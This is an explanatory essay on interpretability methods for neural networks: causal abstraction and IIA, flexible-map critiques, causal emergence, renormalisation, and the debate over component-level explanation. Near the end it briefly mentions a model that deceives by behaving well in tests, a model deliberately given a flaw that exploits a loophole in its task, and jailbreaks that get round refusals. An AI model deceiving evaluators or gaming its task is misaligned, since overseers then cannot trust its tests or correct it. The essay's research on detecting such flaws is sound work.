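Here 𝓛 is the network, 𝓗 is the high-level model, x is an input, and I ← i means setting the activations I to the values i. The function τ, which comes from the alignment map, translates the network's states into the high-level model's. On the left, we intervene on the network and translate the result. On the right, we translate the input and the intervention, then apply them to the high-level model. The two sides must match for every input and every intervention. Real networks rarely meet this standard, so IIA measures how close they come.

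Different neurons may carry S in different networks. Researchers can still test the same high-level model in each network by using a separate map for each. This makes the method suitable for studying a pattern that persists while the parts vary.

### Finding a variable that many neurons share

Early versions of the method gave each high-level variable its own set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show how this can fail, using a tiny network that should answer "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden neurons have the activations

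$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. A natural high-level model has one variable for each input. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying the first variable should change the answer to "true". But copying h₁ gives a total of only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false".

The hypothesis fails only because each neuron mixes the two inputs. The weights rotate the inputs by 20°, and rotating the activations back gives two coordinates that each equal one input. Swapping the first coordinate gives a total of 1.88, and the answer changes as predicted.

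In a larger network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search learns it:

1. Choose a high-level variable, a layer to search, and the number of dimensions k that the variable may occupy.
2. Start with a random rotation R of the layer's activations.
3. Run a base input and a source input, and rotate both sets of activations.
4. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, then rotate back.
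5. Let the network finish, and adjust R so that the output predicted by the high-level model becomes more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat with many pairs, then measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the search.

The coordinates outside the first k hold other variables and activity that doesn't affect the task, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) assigns to a separate "extra" subspace. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes choosing k by repeating the search with different values and keeping the best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version of the search that learns k along with the rotation, and applies it to the language model Alpaca.

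Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects. The right answer was "yes" if both pairs matched or if neither did. Their high-level model had one variable for whether the first pair matched and another for whether the second pair did. The search found a rotation with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

They also got 100% with a language model that predicted whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by one word. Their high-level variable was whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". But they could split the subspace for this variable into separate representations of the two words. This is the ambiguity in the adding example, where copying two numbers looks the same as copying their sum. They couldn't split the first network's variables for matching pairs this way, which is better evidence that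 the network had computed whether each pair matched.

### What an unrestricted map can do

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then, under five assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the task the network performs.

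| Assumption | Is it plausible? |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable | Yes, for text |
| Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer | Almost certainly true of untrained transformers, ignoring rounding, and roughly true in practice |
| In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output | It can fail in theory, but seems to hold for language models |
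| The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order | Likely for large networks |
| The network solves the task | Usually, since few people would study one that doesn't |

The adding network shows roughly why this works. Its activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the sum of the first two numbers from them, even if the network never does. After the swap, the map must convert "S is 9 and everything else comes from 1, 2, 3" back into activations. No ordinary input produces that combination, so the map can assign it activations that make the network output 12. The map then contains the algorithm, and we can't learn from a perfect score how the network adds.

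Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks of various sizes. They first repeated the experiment on matching pairs. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the network's third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept its two comparisons. With the more flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the comparisons were.

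They then tested Pythia language models on the Mary and John task. Their high-level model had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". The flexible maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models had random weights and couldn't do the task, so the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task, doesn't cover them. But the result is arguably worse for the method, because a network that has learned nothing can still produce a perfect IIA.

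### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, IIA with a rotation rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy during training, and approached 100% only when training was complete. IIA with an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout, even before the model had learned the task. So only the rotation distinguished the trained model from the untrained one.

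But the restriction assumes that networks represent variables linearly, as directions. If IIA is low, the network may not use the variable, or it may store it in a way that no rotation can isolate. Researchers have found such non-linear representations in small recurrent networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, say that nobody has yet found a causal variable represented non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. That makes the assumption more reasonable for these models, although most searches have used linear methods, which would tend to miss exceptions.

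Linear maps can also be too permissive. Geiger, Harding and Icard use a logic circuit to illustrate the general problem, and we can adapt their example to addition. Suppose one neuron, p, computes the sum of the first two numbers, while another, t, adds all three directly from the input. The network outputs t and never uses p. We can also describe this network by p and t − p instead of p and t. These values are 3 and 3 for the base input 1, 2, 3, and 9 and 6 for the source input 4, 5, 6. Replacing the base value of p with the source value gives 9 and 3, so t = 12, as the hypothesis predicts.

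This map is linear but isn't a rotation. It would score 100% on every pair of inputs, even though the network doesn't compute the sum of the first two numbers on the way to its answer. Overwriting p alone reveals the problem, because the output doesn't change. Rotations can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned some of the task themselves.

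Allowing slightly more complex maps doesn't solve the problem, because researchers have no agreed way to decide how much added complexity a better score justifies. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes using rules from linguistics to limit which structures researchers look for. This could help where linguists already have a detailed theory, but it could also make researchers overlook a network that produces the right words in a way no linguist has thought of.

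### Testing the map on new inputs

Another reply is that a good map should work on inputs it wasn't trained on. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their flexible map did badly on the new names, which suggests that it had partly memorised the old ones. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map will generalise. In the matching-pairs task, for instance, even the flexible maps stayed near 50% for an algorithm that stores the first object and computes the answer from there.

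This reply is weaker than it seems. The flexible maps generalised to new sentences when the names were familiar, and Sutter and colleagues don't know why. So researchers have to decide which kinds of new input matter, and a map that passes one test may fail a harder one. A failure is also ambiguous, because the network itself may treat the new inputs differently. Some misleading maps also work on new inputs, such as the one based on p and t − p, which works for any three numbers.

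Passing a finite set of tests doesn't guarantee that an explanation will hold on untested inputs, either. The comments on a forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, include a simple argument for this. For any network that matches a high-level model on n inputs, one can define another that behaves identically on those inputs but breaks the match on input n + 1. For example, a network might add correctly unless one of the numbers exceeds 1,000, in which case it outputs 0. Extending a tested explanation to untested inputs therefore requires assuming that the network has no such exceptions. That assumption is often reasonable, but the swaps don't establish it.

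### Implementing an algorithm and explaining a behaviour

Philosophers debated a similar problem before neural networks were the main example. Hilary Putnam and John Searle pointed out that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object counts as running almost any program. Many philosophers responded by requiring the mapping to preserve cause and effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard observe that the theorem is a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's challenge, because its maps do preserve cause and effect.

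They respond by separating implementation from explanation. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if researchers can do two things:

1. Translate the network's variables into a new set without losing information, as when they replace p and t with p and t − p.
2. Group the new variables so that each group plays the part of one variable in the algorithm, and interventions on the two correspond.

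They call this abstraction-under-translation, and they are inclined to accept it as a minimal definition even when the translation is unrestricted. If the map is perfect, researchers can still use it to control the network, since they can set S to 9 and get the output that the algorithm predicts. Their definition therefore lets a network implement many algorithms at once, including some that nobody would use to explain its behaviour.

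An explanation must also support predictions, because people usually want to know what a system will do with inputs they haven't tried, or after further training. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who can judge whether two pairs match when the objects are shapes and faces. If she does this by comparing the objects within each pair and then comparing the two results, and she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should be able to do the task with arrows. If she can't, that algorithm at best describes how she handles shapes and faces.

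The same applies to a language model that judges whether a price falls between two numbers. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite research in which causal variables found with linear maps helped predict whether models would still succeed when an incidental detail of the task changed, such as the price being in Turkish lira. An algorithm is more likely to support such predictions if the network sets the same internal variables on new inputs, and a contrived map gives little reason to expect that it will.

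On this account, a high IIA isn't enough to show that an algorithm explains a behaviour. Whether it does also depends on what people want to predict, and possibly on how the network learns, so two researchers with different interests could judge the same map differently. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this. They expect the right restrictions on maps to vary between tasks and between kinds of system, but they don't offer a procedure for finding them.

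### Checking the tests on systems with known explanations

Researchers can at least test whether a measure such as IIA rejects explanations they know to be wrong. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of ten simulated systems with accepted high-level explanations. The systems include a gas, whose many particles roughly obey the ideal gas law; a population of predators and prey; a small transformer with hand-specified computations; and the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers. For each system, the researchers also made deliberately incorrect versions of the explanation.

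They compared more than 30 measures. Some checked only whether the explanation reproduced the system's outputs, and others measured how much information the two shared. Only measures based on interventions reliably separated good explanations from bad ones, and not all of those did. Six further tests each contained a subtle flaw, and IIA detected only two of the flaws. IIA can miss errors in intermediate variables because it evaluates only the final output.

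Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues propose a different measure, the causal abstraction error:

$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(\mathcal{E}(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(\nu)),\ \tau(\mathcal{M}(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(\mu)))\big)\Big]$$

Here 𝓔 is the explanation, 𝓜 is the system, ν is an intervention on the explanation, and μ is a matching intervention on the system. Y can include intermediate variables as well as the output, and D measures how far the prediction is from the result. A valid explanation should score close to zero.

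The measure also disturbs parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. Suppose the adding network's output depends partly on a neuron that the hypothesis ignores. Swaps of S might all give the right answer as long as that neuron behaves normally, but setting the neuron to random values would change the output and expose the omission. The full measure detected all six flaws, but it missed two of them without this step.

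About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the broken explanations. The number of tests needed to find an error depends mainly on how rare the error is, rather than on the size of the network. If an explanation is wrong for 1% of inputs, a researcher needs about 300 random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the error.

The study leaves the dilemma about flexible maps unresolved. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues wrote the correct maps by hand, and they acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass. The benchmark shows that the new measure rejects bad explanations better than IIA does when the map is sensible. It provides less evidence about maps that researchers have to learn from a large language model, where nobody knows the right answer.

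### Comparing networks without interpreting them

Sometimes the question is only whether two networks work in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to answer this without first saying what that way is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they generate a sample:

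1. Make several versions of each network by changing components that don't seem to matter for the task. These versions should all share the original's interpretation.
2. Take two versions of one network and one version of the other. Check whether the first version's activations are closer to those of its sibling than to those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations.
3. Repeat this many times in both directions, and let q be the share of comparisons in which the sibling is closer.

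They then calculate a score called congruity:

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |2q - 1|$$

If the networks share an interpretation, the sibling should be closer only about half the time, so q is 0.5 and congruity is 1. If the sibling is always closer, q is 1 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand and made 100 variants of each. Four of the solutions sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Congruity was high between variants of the same solution. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. The score therefore seems to reflect degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

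On the Mary and John task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two. This fits Tigges and colleagues' finding that Pythia models were similar to one another and different from GPT-2. But the families also differ in design and training data, and a shared design can raise similarity scores by itself, so differences in algorithm may not explain the whole gap. The hand-written transformers are better evidence on this point, because variants of the same solution had different architectures.

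The method also has some of the problems described earlier. Researchers need a circuit search to decide which components they can safely change, and repeated searches often return different circuits. The method compares activations using linear transformations, so it may miss nonlinear similarities. Sun and Toneva's theory also requires restricting which maps are acceptable, because otherwise every circuit can implement every interpretation and comparing implementations reveals nothing.

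Sun and Toneva hope researchers will be able to study a small model and apply the results to a larger one that shares its interpretation. High congruity would be a reason to try this, but researchers would still have to work out what the small model does. They could then run the same swaps on the large model and check whether its outputs change as predicted.

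## Coarse-grained descriptions and what they say about causes

An interchange intervention tests a high-level model that a researcher has already thought of. Some researchers instead calculate the best macro description directly from the micro one by coarse-graining, which groups many micro states into one macro state, as "20°C" groups a vast number of arrangements of air molecules. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, argue that a macro description can tell us more about causes than the micro description does, even though grouping discards information.

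### Effective information in a four-state system

Their argument relies on effective information, which measures how much a system's next state depends on its present one when an experimenter sets the present state at random. For a system with n states, it is

$$\mathrm{EI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_{ij}\log_2\frac{p_{ij}}{q_j}$$

Here pᵢⱼ is the chance of moving from state i to state j, and qⱼ is the overall chance that state j comes next when the experimenter chooses every starting state equally often.

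Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to 1, 2 or 3 with equal chance. In state 4, it stays where it is. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, describes a family of systems that includes this one. We can calculate its effective information in four steps:

1. Set the system to each state a quarter of the time. Each state then also comes next a quarter of the time.
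2. Starting in state 1 raises the chance of each of the states 1, 2 and 3 from 1/4 to 1/3. This is worth log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The same goes for starting in 2 or 3.
3. Starting in state 4 raises the chance of state 4 from 1/4 to 1, which is worth 2 bits.
4. The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, or 0.81 bits.

Grouping states 1 to 3 gives a macro state A, and state 4 becomes macro state B. Each macro state always leads to itself. If the experimenter sets A and B equally often, setting either one raises the chance that it comes next from 1/2 to 1, so the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel and colleagues call this kind of increase in effective information causal emergence.

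A description with fewer states can score higher because effective information has two factors:

$$\mathrm{EI} = \log_2 n \times (\text{determinism} - \text{convergence})$$

Determinism is 1 if each state has only one possible successor, and 0 if the next state is completely random. Convergence is 0 if all states are equally common as successors, and 1 if every state has the same successor. (Hoel calls it degeneracy, but biologists use that word more broadly.) The micro description scores 2 × (0.41 − 0) and the macro description scores 1 × (1 − 0). Grouping the states halves the first factor but more than doubles the second.

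The gap can be much larger. If 999 states mix among themselves and one always leads back to itself, the micro value is about 0.01 bits, but the value for two groups is still 1 bit. The gap can also occur without randomness. Hoel gives the example of a network of six AND gates, each of which switches on only if both its inputs are on. Many states of this network lead to the same next state, and grouping them raises the effective information from 2.43 bits to 3.

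Hoel compares this to sending messages over a noisy channel. Someone who uses the signals 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often sends less information than the channel can carry, because the receiver can't tell the first three apart. A good code avoids this loss, and he thinks a macro description does something similar. But a code is only a way of using a channel, and the sender could do just as well by using the original four signals in different proportions.

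### Whether the gain comes from the choice of interventions

The two calculations above used different proportions. In the micro calculation, the experimenter chose states 1 to 3 three quarters of the time, but in the macro calculation they chose A only half the time. We can make the two match by giving the micro states weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. Starting in state 1 then raises the chances of states 1, 2 and 3 from 1/6 to 1/3 each, and starting in state 4 raises its chance from 1/2 to 1. Each doubling gives 1 bit, so the micro value is also 1 bit and the gain disappears. If we instead keep the even micro weights and choose A three quarters of the time, both values are 0.81 bits.

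The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes this objection to causal emergence in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. In his example, states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1 and state 8 stays put, so grouping the first seven states raises the value from 0.54 bits to 1 bit. He calls the gain a normalisation issue. If the macro weights have to follow from the micro weights, knowing the exact state always lets us predict at least as well as knowing the group, because the exact state determines the group.

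Grouping therefore can't raise effective information when all the groups are the same size, because equal weights on the states then give equal weights on the groups. The gain in the four-state system depends on one group having three states and the other having one.

Aaronson accepts that there are causes at higher levels. In his example, he scratched his nose because it itched, and a story about subatomic particles would be a poor substitute for that explanation. He denies only that such causes are a problem for people who think that particles and their laws fix everything else. Hoel accepts that the macro descriptions in his examples reduce to micro ones, so they disagree about a fairly narrow question, whether the extra bits measure anything that the micro description lacks.

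### The defenders' replies

One reply is that an experimenter should choose the weights. Hoel compares effective information to a randomised trial, in which researchers assign a treatment themselves so that people's usual habits don't distort the result. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), he adds that tying macro weights to micro ones would have absurd results. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, we would have to weight "on" and "off" by the numbers of atoms involved.

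This is a good reason to give "on" and "off" equal weight, but not to give every arrangement of atoms equal weight in the micro description used for comparison, since we could also choose arrangements so that the switch is on half the time. The comparison with trials has a similar weakness, because a drug's average effect doesn't depend on what share of the patients receive it, whereas effective information depends on how often the experimenter chooses each state.

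Another reply is that other measures of causation show the same gain. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) tested a range of them on a small simulated system and found gains in every case except overall effective information under the observational distribution (how often each state actually occurs). The paper acknowledges that Aaronson had pointed out this exception, and answers that effective information calculated this way is just mutual information, a measure of statistical association not traditionally used to measure causation.

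Hoel's 2025 revision drops the factor log₂ n from the measure and keeps only determinism minus convergence, which is effective information divided by log₂ n. Hoel still recommends even weights but says that the theory no longer needs them. We can check this on the four-state system, where "matching weights" means that state 4 gets half of the interventions in every row.

| Description | Effective information, even weights | Effective information, matching weights | Revised score, even weights | Revised score, matching weights |
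|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | 0.81 bits | 1 bit | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| States 1 and 2 grouped | 0.92 bits | 1 bit | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| States 1, 2 and 3 grouped | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |

Hoel is right that the revised score rises with either set of weights, but with matching weights it rises only because we divide the same 1 bit by a smaller number. The score measures how much of the available range a description uses, so the macro description is more efficient but gives no more information about what happens next.

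In one of Hoel's examples, eight states form two groups of four, and each state leads at random to a state in its group. Effective information is 1 bit before and after grouping, so there is no causal emergence under the original theory, but the revised score rises from 0.33 to 1. Hoel then gradually changes the system until every state leads only to itself. Grouping now reduces effective information from 3 bits to 1, but the revised score is 1 either way. Hoel breaks such ties by preferring the description with the least grouping.

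The revision also drops the search for a single best level. It follows a path from the finest description to a coarser one and counts each rise in the score as that level's causal contribution. In the four-state system with even weights, grouping states 1 and 2 contributes 0.17, and then adding state 3 to the group contributes 0.42. Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, calls a system more complex if its gains are spread over more levels. In this version, the contributions depend on which path someone chooses.

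Hoel has a better argument that doesn't need these scores. A thermostat reads 20°C because of the room's temperature. The exact arrangement of the air molecules isn't necessary, because many other arrangements would produce the same reading. Similarly, starting in state 2 guarantees that the next state will be in A, but so does starting in state 1 or 3. Once we know the group, the exact state makes no further difference to what happens next, which is Woodward's conditional irrelevance. This holds for any choice of weights. We therefore don't need to claim that the macro description adds anything in this system, only that it loses nothing about how the present affects the future.

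Grouping does lose other information, because someone who knows only that the system is in A can't tell which of three states it is in. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes later work that requires macro states to have high effective information and to predict micro states to a set accuracy. The accuracy needed depends on what people want the description for.

Klein and colleagues applied the original measure to the networks of interacting proteins in more than 1,800 species, according to the review *Emergence* (2025). They generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. This may reflect a real difference in how the networks are organised, but we would need to check whether the result holds under a different choice of weights.

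### Renormalisation

Physicists have another way to find out which details matter. Renormalisation is the technique that Batterman and Rice use to explain why a minimal model can stand in for a real fluid. It repeatedly removes fine detail and tracks what happens to the quantities that remain. A long list of independent random numbers, all drawn from the same distribution, is enough to show how it works:

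1. Group the numbers into pairs.
2. Replace each pair with its average.
3. Rescale by multiplying every average by √2, which restores the original spread.
4. See which quantities have grown and which have shrunk, then repeat.

Each round multiplies the mean by √2, leaves the spread unchanged, and divides the skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) by √2. After ten rounds, each number summarises 1,024 of the originals, the mean is 32 times as large, and the skewness is 1/32 of what it was. Physicists call a quantity "relevant" if it grows, "irrelevant" if it shrinks, and "marginal" if it stays about the same. Very different starting distributions end up close to a bell curve, so their other details stop mattering.

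This works because the numbers are independent. If they were all copies of one another, averaging wouldn't remove anything, and the skewness would remain after every round.

Physicists studying a magnet group neighbouring atoms into blocks, then group the blocks, and track how strongly neighbouring blocks affect each other. They choose neighbours because most physical interactions are local. A neural network has no such obvious way to group its parts.

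### Scale-aware interpretability

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want to develop a version of renormalisation for neural networks. They hope that networks learn coarse and fine structure separately enough for a similar method to work, but they don't claim that networks are renormalisable in the physicist's strict sense.

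Their clearest example is a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise. Adding noise to a picture wipes out textures first and overall shapes later, so the amount of noise gives a natural scale from fine to coarse. Language models have several candidate scales. One is the length of text over which a property of the text stays the same, since a passage's topic changes more slowly than its grammar. Another is the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, since larger dictionaries tend to split broad features into narrower ones. Greenspan and colleagues doubt that any single setting of this kind is the right scale.

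A researcher using such a method would start with a set of features, a scale, and a cutoff below which to ignore detail. They would also choose what the simplified description has to preserve, such as the model's next-token predictions or a measure of deception, and how much error to allow. The method should then return a smaller set of features, ranked by importance, with a limit on how much the discarded ones can matter. We can write the strongest version of that limit as

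$$|X(h+\delta) - X(h)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every permitted } \delta$$

where h is the network's state, X is the behaviour of interest, δ is a change confined to the discarded features, and ε is the error allowed. The word "every" makes this a worst-case guarantee. A sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations well on average offers nothing like it, because a model could behave dangerously on one prompt in a million without noticeably affecting the average. Greenspan and colleagues think a weaker guarantee, about what is probable, is more realistic.

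Either guarantee would require what physicists call a separation of scales, where fine details can vary within some range without much effect on the coarse behaviour. The coarse features would have to summarise everything about the finer ones that matters for X. The method would also have to group parts that interact closely in the network, or the simplified description could contain many complicated long-range connections.

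If discarding the fine details changes the behaviour too much, the researcher may have chosen the wrong scale, the wrong cutoff or the wrong measure of importance. The discarded details may also include what physicists call a dangerously irrelevant quantity, which shrinks with each round of coarse-graining, and so looks safe to ignore, but still affects the large-scale behaviour.

So far this is mostly a plan. Greenspan and colleagues propose a toy model to show how a network's features combine at different scales, and a general tool to find such features in real models, but leave both for future work. They cite early progress, some of it their own, including less idealised theories of renormalisation in deep networks, a possible scale based on how models split text into tokens, and code for generating artificial data with a known hierarchy. They expect to prove a separation of scales first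 in toy models and under restricted conditions. None of the results they describe is a worst-case guarantee about a working language model.

### Choosing neurons by mapping entropy

A more modest method already works on small networks. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, simplify a layer by keeping some of its neurons and ignoring the rest. They record only whether each neuron's activation is positive or negative, so each input produces a pattern of signs. They then ask how well someone who sees only the neurons they kept could reconstruct how often each full pattern occurs. The reconstruction shares the probability of each partial pattern equally among the full patterns that fit it, and its error is the mapping entropy:

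$$S_{\text{map}} = \sum_{\phi} p(\phi)\log\frac{p(\phi)}{\bar p(\phi)}$$

Here φ is a full pattern, p is how often it occurs, and p̄ is its reconstructed frequency. For a given number of neurons, they choose the set that minimizes this error, without using the network's outputs or the correct answers to the task.

Suppose a layer has two independent neurons, the first positive for 90% of inputs and the second for 50%. If we keep only the first and guess that the second is positive half the time, the guess is exactly right and the mapping entropy is zero. Keeping only the second and making the same guess about the first gives a mapping entropy of 0.53 bits, because the first is positive much more often than that. The method therefore keeps the first neuron, although the second varies more, and this would be the wrong choice if the network's answer depended entirely on the second.

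Mele and colleagues first tested the method on "student" networks that learn to imitate a smaller "teacher". One teacher had two hidden neurons, and its student had ten, five exact copies of each. When limited to two neurons, the method kept one copy of each. It did the same with a teacher of five neurons and a student of 25. The neurons in trained students were only approximate copies, and the method had to keep four neurons for the smaller teacher and 15 for the larger one before it represented all the teacher's neurons equally.

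The next network had 30 hidden neurons and learned to distinguish two kinds of random pattern. After training, half of its neurons responded to a small part of the input, and the other half responded to waves across the whole input. Either half was enough to tell the patterns apart. Early in training, the method chose almost only neurons of the first type. Later in training, it still did this when it kept very few neurons, but it chose almost only the second type when it kept ten or more. It rarely mixed the two. So the list of "most informative" neurons depended on the stage of training and the length of the list, even though the network had two ways of doing the task throughout the later stages.

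They then removed the neurons that the method hadn't chosen and measured the network's accuracy. With 8 or 12 of the 30 neurons left, it was usually more accurate than networks that kept a random set of the same size. With 22 left, there was almost no difference. A similar network that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s gave much the same result, with the clearest advantage when it kept between 3 and 12 neurons.

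Removing neurons from the pattern classifier also shifted its output, so Mele and colleagues had to readjust one number, the output bias, before measuring accuracy. Without this adjustment, the smaller networks got only about half the answers right. The researchers compared the method only with random choices of neurons, not with the usual pruning methods, which use information about the task. The results show that patterns of activity help identify which neurons matter, but we don't know how well they do this compared with the alternatives. The method produces a list of components, so to find a robust pattern, a researcher would still have to explain why two different lists can both work.

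### What large language models may not offer

All of these methods have to choose from an enormous number of possible descriptions. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) arranges all the ways of grouping a system's states from finest to coarsest. Four states have 15 possible groupings, eight have 4,140, and 20 have about 52 trillion. Ten neurons that can only be on or off already have 1,024 states. Choosing which neurons to keep is easier, but there are still about 155 million ways to choose 15 from 30. Mele and colleagues could check every choice only in their smallest network, so they used an approximate search for the others.

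Hoel suggests some shortcuts. For example, no grouping can add more than 1 minus the revised score of the micro description. That limit is 0.59 for the four-state system, and grouping states 1 to 3 reaches it. But we can't tell from the limit which grouping to use, and the approximate searches he suggests may stop at a description that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

Measuring effective information requires setting a system's states at random, which causes a further problem with language models. A model's activations are long lists of continuous numbers, and almost any random list would be unlike anything that real text produces. We might then learn little from the model's response about how it normally works. Researchers could use only activations from real text, but they would have to decide how often to use each one, and Aaronson's objection is about that choice.

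It is also unclear whether language models have a separation of scales. Physicists can often ignore small details because nearby parts interact most strongly and many small effects cancel out. In a transformer, an attention head can connect the first word of a long prompt directly to the last, and a small detail such as the word "not" can reverse the right answer. Greenspan and colleagues warn that even a coarse description of a network may need very many features.

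They suggest testing for a separation of scales by varying only the supposedly irrelevant features and checking that the behaviour barely changes. This could quickly expose a bad description, but it can't guarantee worst-case behaviour, because random tests easily miss rare failures that someone searching for a harmful prompt might find.

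## Which explanations help to predict and control behaviour

People want an explanation of a language model to help them predict what the model will do with new inputs, change what it does, and find rare failures. An explanation can be good for one of these purposes and poor for another. For example, if we know that a model refuses most requests for help with weapons, we can predict its usual answer. But from that alone we can't work out how to make the model refuse more reliably, or which odd wording would get round the refusal.

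| Use | What an explanation by components must provide | What an explanation by robust pattern must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | Which parts will be active, and what they will do together | The range of inputs over which the pattern holds |
| Changing behaviour | A part that affects this behaviour and little else, with nothing compensating for the change | A variable that someone can set, with the same effect whichever parts carry it |
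| Finding rare failures | A nearly complete list of parts, and a way to search their combinations | The conditions under which the pattern breaks down |

### The argument for starting from the top

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against explaining language models by their components. They regard a language model as a complex system, with a huge number of parts and weak connections between them. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain what someone does by adding up what each neuron contributes. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise begin with large-scale properties.

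They also argue that a leading model is unlikely to have an explanation short enough for a person to use. Its weights take up terabytes, but a person can only work with an explanation of about a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. This argument is persuasive about explaining a whole model at once, but it matters less for a single behaviour, because an explanation of how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" can leave out nearly everything else the model does.

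Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, describing the returns so far as "roughly nonexistent". In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months working out how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did one task. The parts they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Other researchers thought they knew what one neuron in BERT, an early language model, responded to, but in a second dataset it responded most strongly to quite different sentences.

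One of their examples, saliency maps, does not count against components. Kästner and Crook, who favour components, also criticise this kind of input highlighting. Some saliency maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthen or suppress those patterns, for instance to make a model more honest. They point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, and infer that we learn more from how the parts are organised than from the individual parts. The research on compensation supports their observation, but it also shows that researchers can sometimes identify which parts compensate. Representation engineers also often work with a single direction in activation space,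 which is itself a component, so the dispute is partly about which components to use.

### The argument for looking inside

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had argued for detailed internal understanding a month earlier, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. His main worry is deception. A deceptive model might behave well in tests, so good results can't rule deception out. He also hopes that seeing inside a model will let researchers systematically block jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). Developers now discover each one by trial and error.

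Amodei wants something like a brain scan that would reveal a wide range of problems, and he says he would bet strongly on researchers achieving this within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. As evidence of progress, he describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. However, the exercise doesn't show that the tools were necessary, and the teams knew there was a flaw to find.

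Amodei's argument, like Kästner and Crook's, does not settle how large the parts should be. A single direction that reliably tracked deception would serve his purpose as well as a complete circuit. He also accepts that people understand some systems, such as economies and snowflakes, in principle but not in detail.

### Exceptions and long lists

Hendrycks and Hiscott think that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers. Any short explanation will leave those cases out, and they are often the dangerous ones. This is a fair objection to summarising a model with a few features, but it applies equally to their own approach, because a large-scale pattern is also a short description. In Dennett's picture with 1% noise, "five black bars" describes nearly everything but leaves out which nine dots are the wrong colour, and a safety researcher may care only about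 exceptions like these.

A full list of parts would include the exceptions, but someone would still have to find them. Anthropic's researchers extracted over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 250 years of full-time work to check all 30 million. AI systems can label features much faster, but a failure might occur only when two particular features are active together, and 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs.

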